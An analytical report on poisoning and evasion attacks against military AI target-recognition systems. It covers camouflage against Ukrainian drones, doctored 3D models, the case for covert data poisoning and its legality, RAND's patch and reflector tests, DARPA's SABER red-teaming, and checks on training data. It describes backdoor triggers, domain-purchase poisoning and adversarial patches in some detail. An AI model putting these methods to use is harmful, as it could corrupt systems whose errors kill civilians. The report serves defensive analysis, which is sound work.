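UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) reports that Russian forces have painted vivid stripes on vehicles to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted drones. The laboratory's Todd Humphreys explains that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer look like the images developers used to train the classifier. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), he adds that an AI that encounters a striped truck "may not realize what it is looking at". This is evasion, because the stripes exploit gaps in the training data without changing the data.

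Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, since developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. But the Russians would have chosen how to paint the vehicles in those images. If nearly all the striped vehicles in the new collection were lorries, the classifier could learn to treat stripes as evidence of a lorry and might then mislabel a striped missile launcher. There is no sign that Russia has planned this, and it could happen by accident.

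People reviewing the same video will not spot a good dummy, because it was built to fool people. A second type of sensor, such as a thermal camera, may help, because an empty wooden launcher has no warm engine. Later evidence, such as photographs of the wreckage after a strike, may also help. To use that evidence in training, developers need a record of which images came from which sighting. They can then correct or withdraw every image from that sighting once an analyst learns what the object was.

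### 3D models and simulator settings

To tamper with simulator inputs, an attacker needs either write access to a developer's files or a doctored 3D model that the developer chooses to download. The French radar group, for example, downloaded the models for its ten vehicles. This kind of tampering appeals to attackers because a single file affects many images. An attacker who altered one of the group's ten models would have changed a tenth of the training set while leaving all the labels correct.

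Changing one setting in a simulator can affect an entire dataset. If an infrared simulator made every engine too cold, a network trained on its images would learn that military vehicles have cold engines. The network would still pass a test on images from the same simulator.

No case of tampered data entering a military data pipeline appears to be public. MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of cyber defences funded by the NSA, has an entry called *Poison AI/ML Training Data*. It mentions simulated scenes among the data an attacker might corrupt, along with the calibration and ground-truth products that developers trust. The entry concerns space systems and gives no example of an actual attack. Accidental errors are better documented, such as the misplaced part on the French group's BTR-60 model.

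Randomised training like the French group's makes a network less likely to depend on one false reflection, but it does not protect against a change to the vehicle's whole shape.

Developers can compare a 3D model's measurements with published dimensions, and its rendered images with measured ones. They can also commission a second model from someone else and look for differences. Running the same model through two simulators, as the French group did, would not reveal a doctored shape, because both programs would simulate the same shape. These checks are weakest for a new enemy launcher, because developers have few real images of it.

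### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has gone further than any other country in opening combat footage to outside developers. Its main platform, Avengers Labs, has 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, and the ministry adds data continuously. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes the sources as thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

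Foreign access to Ukrainian battlefield data has widened quickly. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that allies could use the data to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). A partnership with Germany followed in April (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Britain signed its own agreement on 24 August. In late September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Ukraine's AI training platform, especially technology that keeps working without communications or satellite navigation (Livingstone, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026).

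Both governments call Britain the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs. Livingstone reconciles this with the earlier announcements by explaining that Kyiv had already shared training data with allies, but not the infrastructure developers use to train models. The first British pilot project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding military bases, which is only distantly related to targeting.

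A second scheme, Brave1 Dataroom, has concentrated on enemy drones. It runs on Palantir software, and service members collected the material for its visual and thermal datasets, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use it, the ministry reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

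The ministry's performance figures for the resulting models are hard to interpret. It reports that a detection system trained on the Avengers data handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects "70% of all enemy targets in real time". In *Smart weapons*, the ministry limits the claim to 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in video streams within one DELTA module. The narrower claim is more believable, because nobody can count targets that no drone filmed. Both figures measure recall, and the ministry gives no false-alarm rate with either. If poisoned data made the system miss one unusual type of launcher, the overall figure would hardly change.

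To protect the data in Avengers Labs, the ministry anonymises it and releases it after a delay, and British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they can't download it. The scheme excludes companies that have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own a business there, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. These safeguards make it harder for Russia to steal the footage or enter the scheme through a front company, but they don't test whether the footage is labelled correctly. Footage of a dummy that fooled a drone crew in DELTA could pass through all of them.

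Because of the ban on downloads, a British unit that acquires a drone model trained inside the perimeter may be unable to examine its training images. The unit would then have to rely on Ukraine's checks or scan the finished model with the kind of tool that TrojAI developed.

A shared collection can also spread a labelling error to every company that trains on it. Its frame count is a poor guide to how many separate scenes it contains. A drone that circles a dummy launcher for five minutes at 30 frames a second records 9,000 frames, equal to 0.18 percent of the Avengers dataset. Developers would normally keep only some of them, but even a few hundred could matter, because poisoning sometimes depends more on the number of examples than on their share of the dataset.

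New data arrives continuously, but neither the ministry nor its partners appear to have published how often they retrain the models. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, notes that recognition models require continuous updates with real-world data as opponents refine their methods of evasion. It also credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye.

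There is no public case of decoys or altered vehicles affecting the training of a Ukrainian model. The striped lorries are evidence that Russia tries to defeat models already in use. Ukraine would have good reason to keep quiet about a poisoned dataset, and might not recognise one, because new camouflage could also explain why a model got worse after retraining. The lack of a public case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

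### The case for covert poisoning

Some military writers want their own side to poison the enemy's data. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for this in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on Articles of War, the website of West Point's Lieber Institute. He writes that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, so the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of those systems before a war. Enemy drones might then misidentify American vehicles. If the enemy discovered the tampering, they might stop trusting their models and return to slower human decisions, which Conti also counts as a gain.

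Conti's legal basis is Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers covert action. Covert action is activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government openly acknowledging its role. The president must approve it in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Conti proposes that an intelligence agency lead the operation with technical help from the Defense Department. His precedent is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, in which military forces supported a Title 50 operation. He also likens poisoning to what special-operations doctrine calls preparation of the environment, which is secret work that creates favourable conditions for a later campaign.

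Conti acknowledges that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind such a peacetime operation, but he would apply its principles as a matter of policy. Distinction would require planners to corrupt only systems with a military purpose. Proportionality would require triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Necessity would require the operation to bring a concrete advantage, though Conti tones down his own claim here, saying that poisoning "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification" but can't guarantee it.

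The essay includes no experiment and no example of a successful operation against a military model. Conti describes poisoning as relatively cheap, but writes that the surest method, a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme, is also the most difficult and riskiest. Such an engineer might achieve more by copying the enemy's plans than by corrupting data.

The demand for precise triggers is even harder to meet. Planners could satisfy distinction and proportionality only if they could predict how the poisoned model would behave, and they would seldom have the enemy's model to test. TNO had full control of its data and detectors, yet its poisoned detectors often misclassified vehicles as military trucks when no patch was present. An enemy drone with that fault might attack civilian cars. Conti recognises that an adversary could keep using a corrupted system and blame the United States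 for the civilians it killed. He treats this mainly as a risk to American legitimacy, but the harm to those civilians is more serious.

Conti points out that the United States is also exposed to retaliation because its military and contractors use open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's armed forces are teaching troops to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed "junk or poisoned data" into an opponent's pipeline. This is evidence of intent and training, but it doesn't establish that China has poisoned anyone's model.

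*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that corrupting data becomes a more attractive military strategy as military AI systems depend more on large amounts of it. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI systems that support decisions, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data for military purposes could also have profound consequences for civilian uses. For instance, if Iran's planners use ordinary commercial models, poisoning those models to mislead the planners would also affect many other users.

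### International law before a war

Title 50 determines who in Washington may order an operation. Whether international law permits the operation is a separate question, which Samuel White of the National University of Singapore examines in *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), also on Articles of War. He argues that the law is fairly clear once an armed conflict exists. A poisoning operation that can reasonably be expected to injure people or cause damage may count as an attack, even if the harm is delayed, and the usual rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply.

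Poisoning works best before a war, while the enemy is still training its models. The law of armed conflict doesn't cover poisoning done in peacetime, even if the harm appears during a later war. Human rights law may restrict some operations, especially those with foreseeable effects on civilian systems, but it is poorly suited to acts abroad that nobody can attribute. White concludes that much peacetime poisoning falls into a legal gap.

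White argues that poisoned data behaves differently from contaminated fuel for an armoured vehicle, so states may need special rules for it even if they have managed without them for other peacetime sabotage. Contaminated fuel ruins some engines soon after the act. Because civilian and military developers reuse and mix datasets, poisoned data can end up in hospitals or aid organisations, perhaps years later, and may be impossible to remove completely. The argument is a good one for images on the open web, but it applies less to a closed collection of radar images that only one army uses.

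White suggests applying the Martens Clause, a provision in law-of-war treaties that keeps people protected by humanitarian principles where no specific rule exists. States would then ask how foreseeable the harm was, how essential the affected system was to civilians, and whether anyone could undo the damage. He concedes that the orthodox reading limits the clause to armed conflict, and that even a wider reading would not produce detailed rules or identify the culprit. Without such a change, Conti's principles would restrain the United States only as long as it chose to follow them.

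### RAND's tests of hiding from AI

Hershkovitz argues that attackers can often cause damage cheaply while defenders pay heavily for detection and repair, and advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur. However, after experiments at RAND, an American research organisation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They add that there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide objects.

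The report deals with evasion. In its scenario, an American force uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable enemy asset, while the enemy tries to stay hidden from the AI.

The team first tested how much an attacker needs to know. It trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, and then digitally altered the test pictures. The network classified 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

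| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The network's weights, design and training data | 8 percent |
| Its design and training data | 10 percent |
| Its training data only | 16 percent |
| Its design only | 15 percent |
| None of these | 18 percent |

An attacker who knew nothing about the network could build a substitute, use it to work out the changes, and do nearly as much damage as one who knew the network. Stolen training data helped only a little, though it would save the considerable work of collecting data. This small-scale result suggests that Ukraine's ban on downloads would do more to add to Russia's work than to prevent evasion.

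Digital versions of patches designed to defeat three vehicle detectors cut detection to nearly zero, but the attack was much harder outdoors. Zhang and colleagues printed the patches, attached them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed from a drone at up to 400 feet. The test gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detectors. The printed patches disturbed the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military surveillance aircraft might watch.

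They add that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would let the detector find a moving vehicle once in 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds. That assumes the frames are independent. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, because the angle and light are almost the same, so the vehicle could stay hidden for longer.

The altitude result also depends on the drone. According to CSIS, Ukrainian systems in combat recognise targets from about a kilometre away on average, and a small patch would be too small to make out at that distance without a strong zoom lens. A drone searching at treetop height could be easier to fool. Russia's stripes, which cover a whole vehicle and require no neural-network calculations, are closer to the cheap methods that RAND favours.

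For radar, the team simulated metal corner reflectors a foot wide and added their echoes to scenes with vehicles from the MSTAR dataset. Reflectors in the middle of the vehicles lowered a detector's mAP from 0.57 to 0.32, while randomly placed ones had no effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors brought its mAP back up to 0.56. Reflectors also attract attention, since bright points in a radar image usually come from man-made objects. An attacker with a transmitter that sends false echoes could hide a vehicle from people as well as software, without having to exploit the AI.

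Part of this reasoning also applies to poisoning, because a backdoor's trigger has to be visible to the sensor too. A small painted mark would fail at a distance, just as the patches on the Jeep did. Poisoning also has practical drawbacks compared with a camouflage net, which works the day a crew puts it up and hides a vehicle from human analysts as well. A poisoner has to act before the other side trains its model and can seldom test the result, and the next retraining may remove the backdoor.

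Other parts of the argument don't apply to poisoned training data. An attacker who poisons the data chooses the trigger the network learns, so it can be a large, plain shape or an ordinary object instead of a fine computed pattern. Poisoning that ruins a whole model, or makes it miss one type of launcher, needs no trigger in the field. Zhang and colleagues left the study of decoys to later research. Their preference for cheaper deception therefore rests on the difficulties they met with patches and reflectors, and on military judgement, rather than on a measured comparison with decoys or poisoned data.

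Their advice on responding to evasion could also make poisoning easier. They draw on the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar, and the side that noticed and replaced a beaten device sooner had the advantage. They think updating an AI model is often trivial once someone has spotted a particular attack. But the update needs new images of whatever the enemy has just changed, and the faster a unit retrains, the less time its analysts have to check those images.

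## Field tests and data checks that could catch these failures

RAND's trial with a Jeep and printed patches was one of the few outdoor tests of an attack on military AI. DARPA has since begun a larger effort, SABER, in which a team of attackers tries to defeat ground vehicles and drones in the field, but no results appear to be public yet. A well-made backdoor would pass most of the checks that developers can run on their data.

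### SABER's premise and design

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announced the SABER programme, points out that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and could see inside the model. The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "are unknown". Known attacks may be weaker in the field, as RAND's patches were, or stronger if an enemy combines them, for example by jamming a drone's radio link and placing a misleading object in its path.

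The programme lasts 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an interview with Bastian, describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles and another nine with drones, which leaves about two months for writing up. In each nine-month period, the attackers, known as a red team, run four experiments of at least a week each. The ground vehicle has to drive itself across rough terrain to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. The drone has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control. The red team gets different amounts of information about each system, to show how much an attacker needs to know.

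Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. The target is to raise R by 20 percent over the baseline by the third experiment and by 40 percent by the fourth. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 to 6 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.6, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, R is 2. If the team halves its preparation time, R rises to 2.4, which meets the 20 percent target even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Readers of any future results will therefore need to see P as well as R.

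The exercises also cover only part of what a targeting model does. The ground vehicle's software classifies terrain rather than tanks. The drone missions are closer to target recognition, though the published plans do not specify what the drones will look for.

BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026, and Lockheed Martin won a $4.7 million contract later that month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but HigherGov, a database of government contracts, dates BAE's two-year contract from February. If the 24 months began then, the ground exercises would end in about March 2027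 and the drone exercises in late 2027, so the lack of results so far is unsurprising. Some results may never be published, because much of the work is secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

### What SABER could show about poisoning

Bastian's diagram of a battlefield system marks eight points of attack. At one, the enemy arranges the surroundings so that sensors record poisoned training data. At another, the enemy breaks into the database. But SABER tests systems that developers have already built, and an attacker can't change a finished drone's weights by staging something in front of it unless somebody retrains the model on the recordings.

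A prospective contractor asked whether the drone and vehicle teams would do so. DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that there were "no guarantees necessarily", but that the programme would test poisoned data pipelines. If those tests go ahead and DARPA releases the results, they could provide the first public evidence on the whole chain of events, because the red team is supposed to gain access to the system as part of the attack, whereas TNO edited its own dataset.

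A convincing test would need a clean twin of the poisoned model, trained on the same data without the poison. The testers would fly both, with and without the trigger in view, and calculate

effect of poisoning = (F_pt − F_p) − (F_ct − F_c)

where F is the share of missions that fail, p and c stand for the poisoned and the clean model, and t means that the trigger is present. If the poisoned drone fails 40 percent of missions with the trigger and 15 percent without it, the trigger seems to add 25 points. If the clean drone's failures also rise, from 10 to 20 percent, then 10 of those points are ordinary evasion and only 15 come from the poisoning. Such measurements require many flights. Even the simpler task of telling a 30 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one takes about 60 flights in each condition for an 80 percent chance of success, which is a lot for one week.

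SABER would not show whether a drone already has someone else's backdoor, because the red team knows only its own triggers. DARPA also excluded defence from the programme's scope, although the red team will pass its findings to the developers. The headline that Lockheed Martin and BAE would "defend" military AI from data poisoning was therefore misleading.

### Which check catches which fault

Developers can check their data without waiting for SABER. The table lists backdoors separately from other poisoning because the two behave very differently in tests.

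| Check | Reality gap | Contamination | Other poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | No | Helps trace it | Helps trace it | Helps trace poisoned images |
| Hashes and signatures | No | Only damage after signing | Only changes after signing | Only changes after signing |
| Relabelling a sample | No | Yes, unless reviewers share the mistake | False labels, if there are enough | Only if the labels are false |
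| Sealed test on measured data | Yes | If the test labels are right | If it lowers general accuracy | No |
| Models from separate sources | If one source is measured | If confined to one source | If confined to one source | When the trigger appears |
| Agreement between sensors | Sometimes | Some outdated records | Some dummies | If the trigger fools only one sensor |
| Monitoring in use | Yes, with confirmed outcomes | With confirmed outcomes | If errors are frequent | Only after its use |

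### Tracing and signing the data

A record of origin for a launcher photograph would list the sensor, place and date, the person who labelled it, and every later change. For a simulated image, it would list the 3D model, the simulator's version and its settings. The NSA guidance of May 2025 recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger where people can add entries but not change old ones. If developers keep a cropped or resized picture, they add it as a new entry. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developers stop and audit the whole database.

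Such a ledger helps developers withdraw images from a source they know is bad, but it does not reveal that a launcher was a dummy, because the drone did film it at the recorded time and place. A dated record of the Minab school would have shown how old the label was, but someone would still have had to act on the date.

To sign a dataset, its publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. A match proves that the key's holder signed this exact file, but not that its labels are right. The Minab record could have carried a valid signature throughout the years it was wrong.

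Two attacks described in the guidance show why it matters when a dataset is signed. Many public image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy them and replace the pictures. Buying enough domains to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and can cost as little as $60 for one called COYO-700M. If the curator stored a hash of each original picture, the download program can reject the replacements. The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots at known times. An attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot could poison up to 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia, according to an analysis cited in the guidance. A hash would not help there, because the curator would compute it from the altered pages.

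The guidance also recommends that each person who changes the data sign the change. Signatures would help trace a run of false labels to one labeller, but would not stop him from signing them. For outside datasets and models, the guidance recommends a certificate that they are free of "known compromised data". A supplier who has never noticed the poisoned data could honestly provide one. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the US government depends on AI it did not design and cannot replicate. An army that starts from a commercial model can keep its own ledger from the day of delivery, but has to trust the supplier about everything before that.

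The guidance does not make any of this compulsory. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, says only that defence contractors and owners of national security systems are "encouraged" to review the guidance.

### Relabelling a sample

Reviewers who see the original label tend to agree with it, so a good check has two people label the same sample separately, without seeing the original labels. Comparing their results also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one reviewer finds a wrong labels, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

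a × b / m

If two reviewers find 60 and 50 errors, 30 of them the same, the estimated total is 100 (60 × 50 ÷ 30). They have found 80 different errors between them, so about 20 remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent and that all errors are equally easy to see. If both reviewers mistake the same type of crane for a launcher, neither will report the error and the estimate will be too low. A second reviewer with different evidence, such as a thermal image or a later photograph, is more useful than one who looks at the same picture.

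A trained model can help choose the sample by flagging labels that differ from its predictions. The model must not have been trained on those images, since it could then have memorised any false labels.

### A sealed test set

Testing on measured data is the most direct way to discover a reality gap. Staff who don't develop the model collect images from places and seasons missing from the training data. They confirm what each object was, using evidence other than the image where they can, and keep the collection from the developers. Each scene must go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The staff then run the finished model and report recall, precision and calibration separately for each condition, so that good results in summer don't hide bad ones in snow.

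Small test sets leave wide uncertainty. If a model finds every launcher in n independent images, its true miss rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at 95 percent confidence. A perfect score on 30 launchers is compatible with missing one in ten, and a perfect score on 300 with missing one in a hundred.

The set also loses value each time developers see a score from it. Suppose 20 models would each find 80 percent of launchers in the long run. On a test with 100 launchers, the luckiest would find about 87 if the models' errors were independent. Developers who picked that model would expect better performance than they would get. Keeping another set for a single final test avoids the problem, and TrojAI's testers held back models for a similar reason.

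Sealing protects the test images from tampering and overuse, but the sealed images won't include a trigger that nobody knows about. An army that wants to look for backdoors still needs a tool like AutoDetect for the images or a TrojAI scanner for the finished model. The set also becomes outdated if the enemy changes camouflage after the staff seal it, because it then measures how well the model would have done against the old camouflage.

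### Comparing models and sensors

Developers who get data from several sources can train a separate model on each and compare the outputs. The NSA guidance recommends combining different models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. The benefit depends heavily on how the army combines their outputs. Suppose three models each find 80 percent of launchers, their errors are independent, and one has a backdoor that makes it miss any launcher with a white ring. Under a majority vote, both clean models have to find the ringed launcher, which happens 64 percent of the time. If one detection is enough to send the image to an analyst, the chance rises to 96 percent, but the analyst also receives the false alarms of all three models.

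The method works less well if the models have something in common, such as the same pretrained network or training footage of the same dummy. It is also hard to use for an army with 24 photographs of each vehicle, because each model trains on only a part of them. One practical version compares a model trained on simulated images with one trained on the few measured images. Disagreement on real images could point to an error in the simulation, though the model trained on measured images may have had too little data.

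Later research has also weakened the guidance's suggestion to add clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Extra clean text did not protect Souly and colleagues' language models, and some clean data even strengthened the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Neither study tested a vehicle detector, but developers should not count on clean data to undo poisoning.

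Sensors can check each other in a similar way. A painted trigger may fool an ordinary camera without changing what a thermal camera records. If each of two sensors finds 90 percent of launchers and gives false alarms on 1 percent of other vehicles, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to one in 10,000 but lowers recall to 81 percent, again assuming independent errors. An enemy can put a heater and metal reflectors in a dummy launcher, and DARPA expects SABER's red team to work against several sensors at once. Sensors also can't establish what a building is used for. In Minab, a radar and a camera could both have confirmed a building at the recorded coordinates, though a recent close-up image might have shown the painted sports field.

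### Monitoring in use

After deployment, operators can track how many alarms the model raises, its confidence scores and how often later evidence confirms the alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the share of correct alarms fell from 64 to 20 percent after a change of season and camera. An analyst who checked 20 alarms would expect to confirm about 13 before the change and 4 after it, so the decline would be obvious within a day.

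Missed launchers are much harder to notice. After the change, the detector missed 8 launchers among 939 vehicles that raised no alarm. An analyst who checked 100 of those vehicles at random would have a 41 percent chance of finding none of the eight. Monitoring only the alarms takes less work but would never find them. It also cannot warn of a backdoor before the enemy uses one, and even afterwards a single launcher hidden this way may look like an ordinary miss.

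### Testing rules and staff in 2025 and 2026

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, a directive first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers their design, testing, fielding and use. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises its requirements that weapons be tested and that people be able to intervene when a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials may have to review a weapon again if its algorithm, targets or environment change substantially.

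It is less clear how far this applies to software like Maven, which recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the software chain behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. The memorandum reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It still includes a duty to test AI systems for security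 and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes plans for standard testing methods, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes a planned AI test range.

Congress has considered going further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, covered one set of proposals in July. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on tests and incidents. The House Armed Services Committee's version would authorise regional testing hubs.

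New rules and ranges need staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic weapons tests. The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. DARPA names the same office among those it hopes will take over SABER's methods.

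The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's AI projects in October 2026. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects, which included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a blog post on the audit, says that the AI oversight office is 70 percent below its intended staffing and that nearly half of its plan for responsible AI is unfinished. The blog is a weak source for the 70 percent figure, and neither account says how many people test targeting models.

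### The argument over speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also harms people. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents quicker adoption as a way to meet "surging demand" from the forces while keeping systems robust and controllable. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Maven's history in Ukraine gives this argument some support. Its models failed in the snow and recovered only after suppliers retrained them on new images, sometimes overnight, so a year of testing would have certified models for conditions that no longer existed.

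Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, made the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth. He warned that compressed testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. The letter gives no example of this, but a backdoor too unreliable to hide a fleet of launchers might still damage an alliance by working once.

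Software can verify hashes in minutes and run a sealed test set in hours, so even a unit that retrains overnight could do both before it uses the new model. Photographing real vehicles in a new season or running a field exercise takes weeks or months. Developers on a compressed schedule are most likely to skip these slower steps, but they can't measure the reality gap without them. A unit under drone attack may reasonably accept that uncertainty in a detector for small drones over an empty field. Accepting it is much harder to justify for a model that ranks buildings in a city, because a planner usually has time to look at a recent picture.
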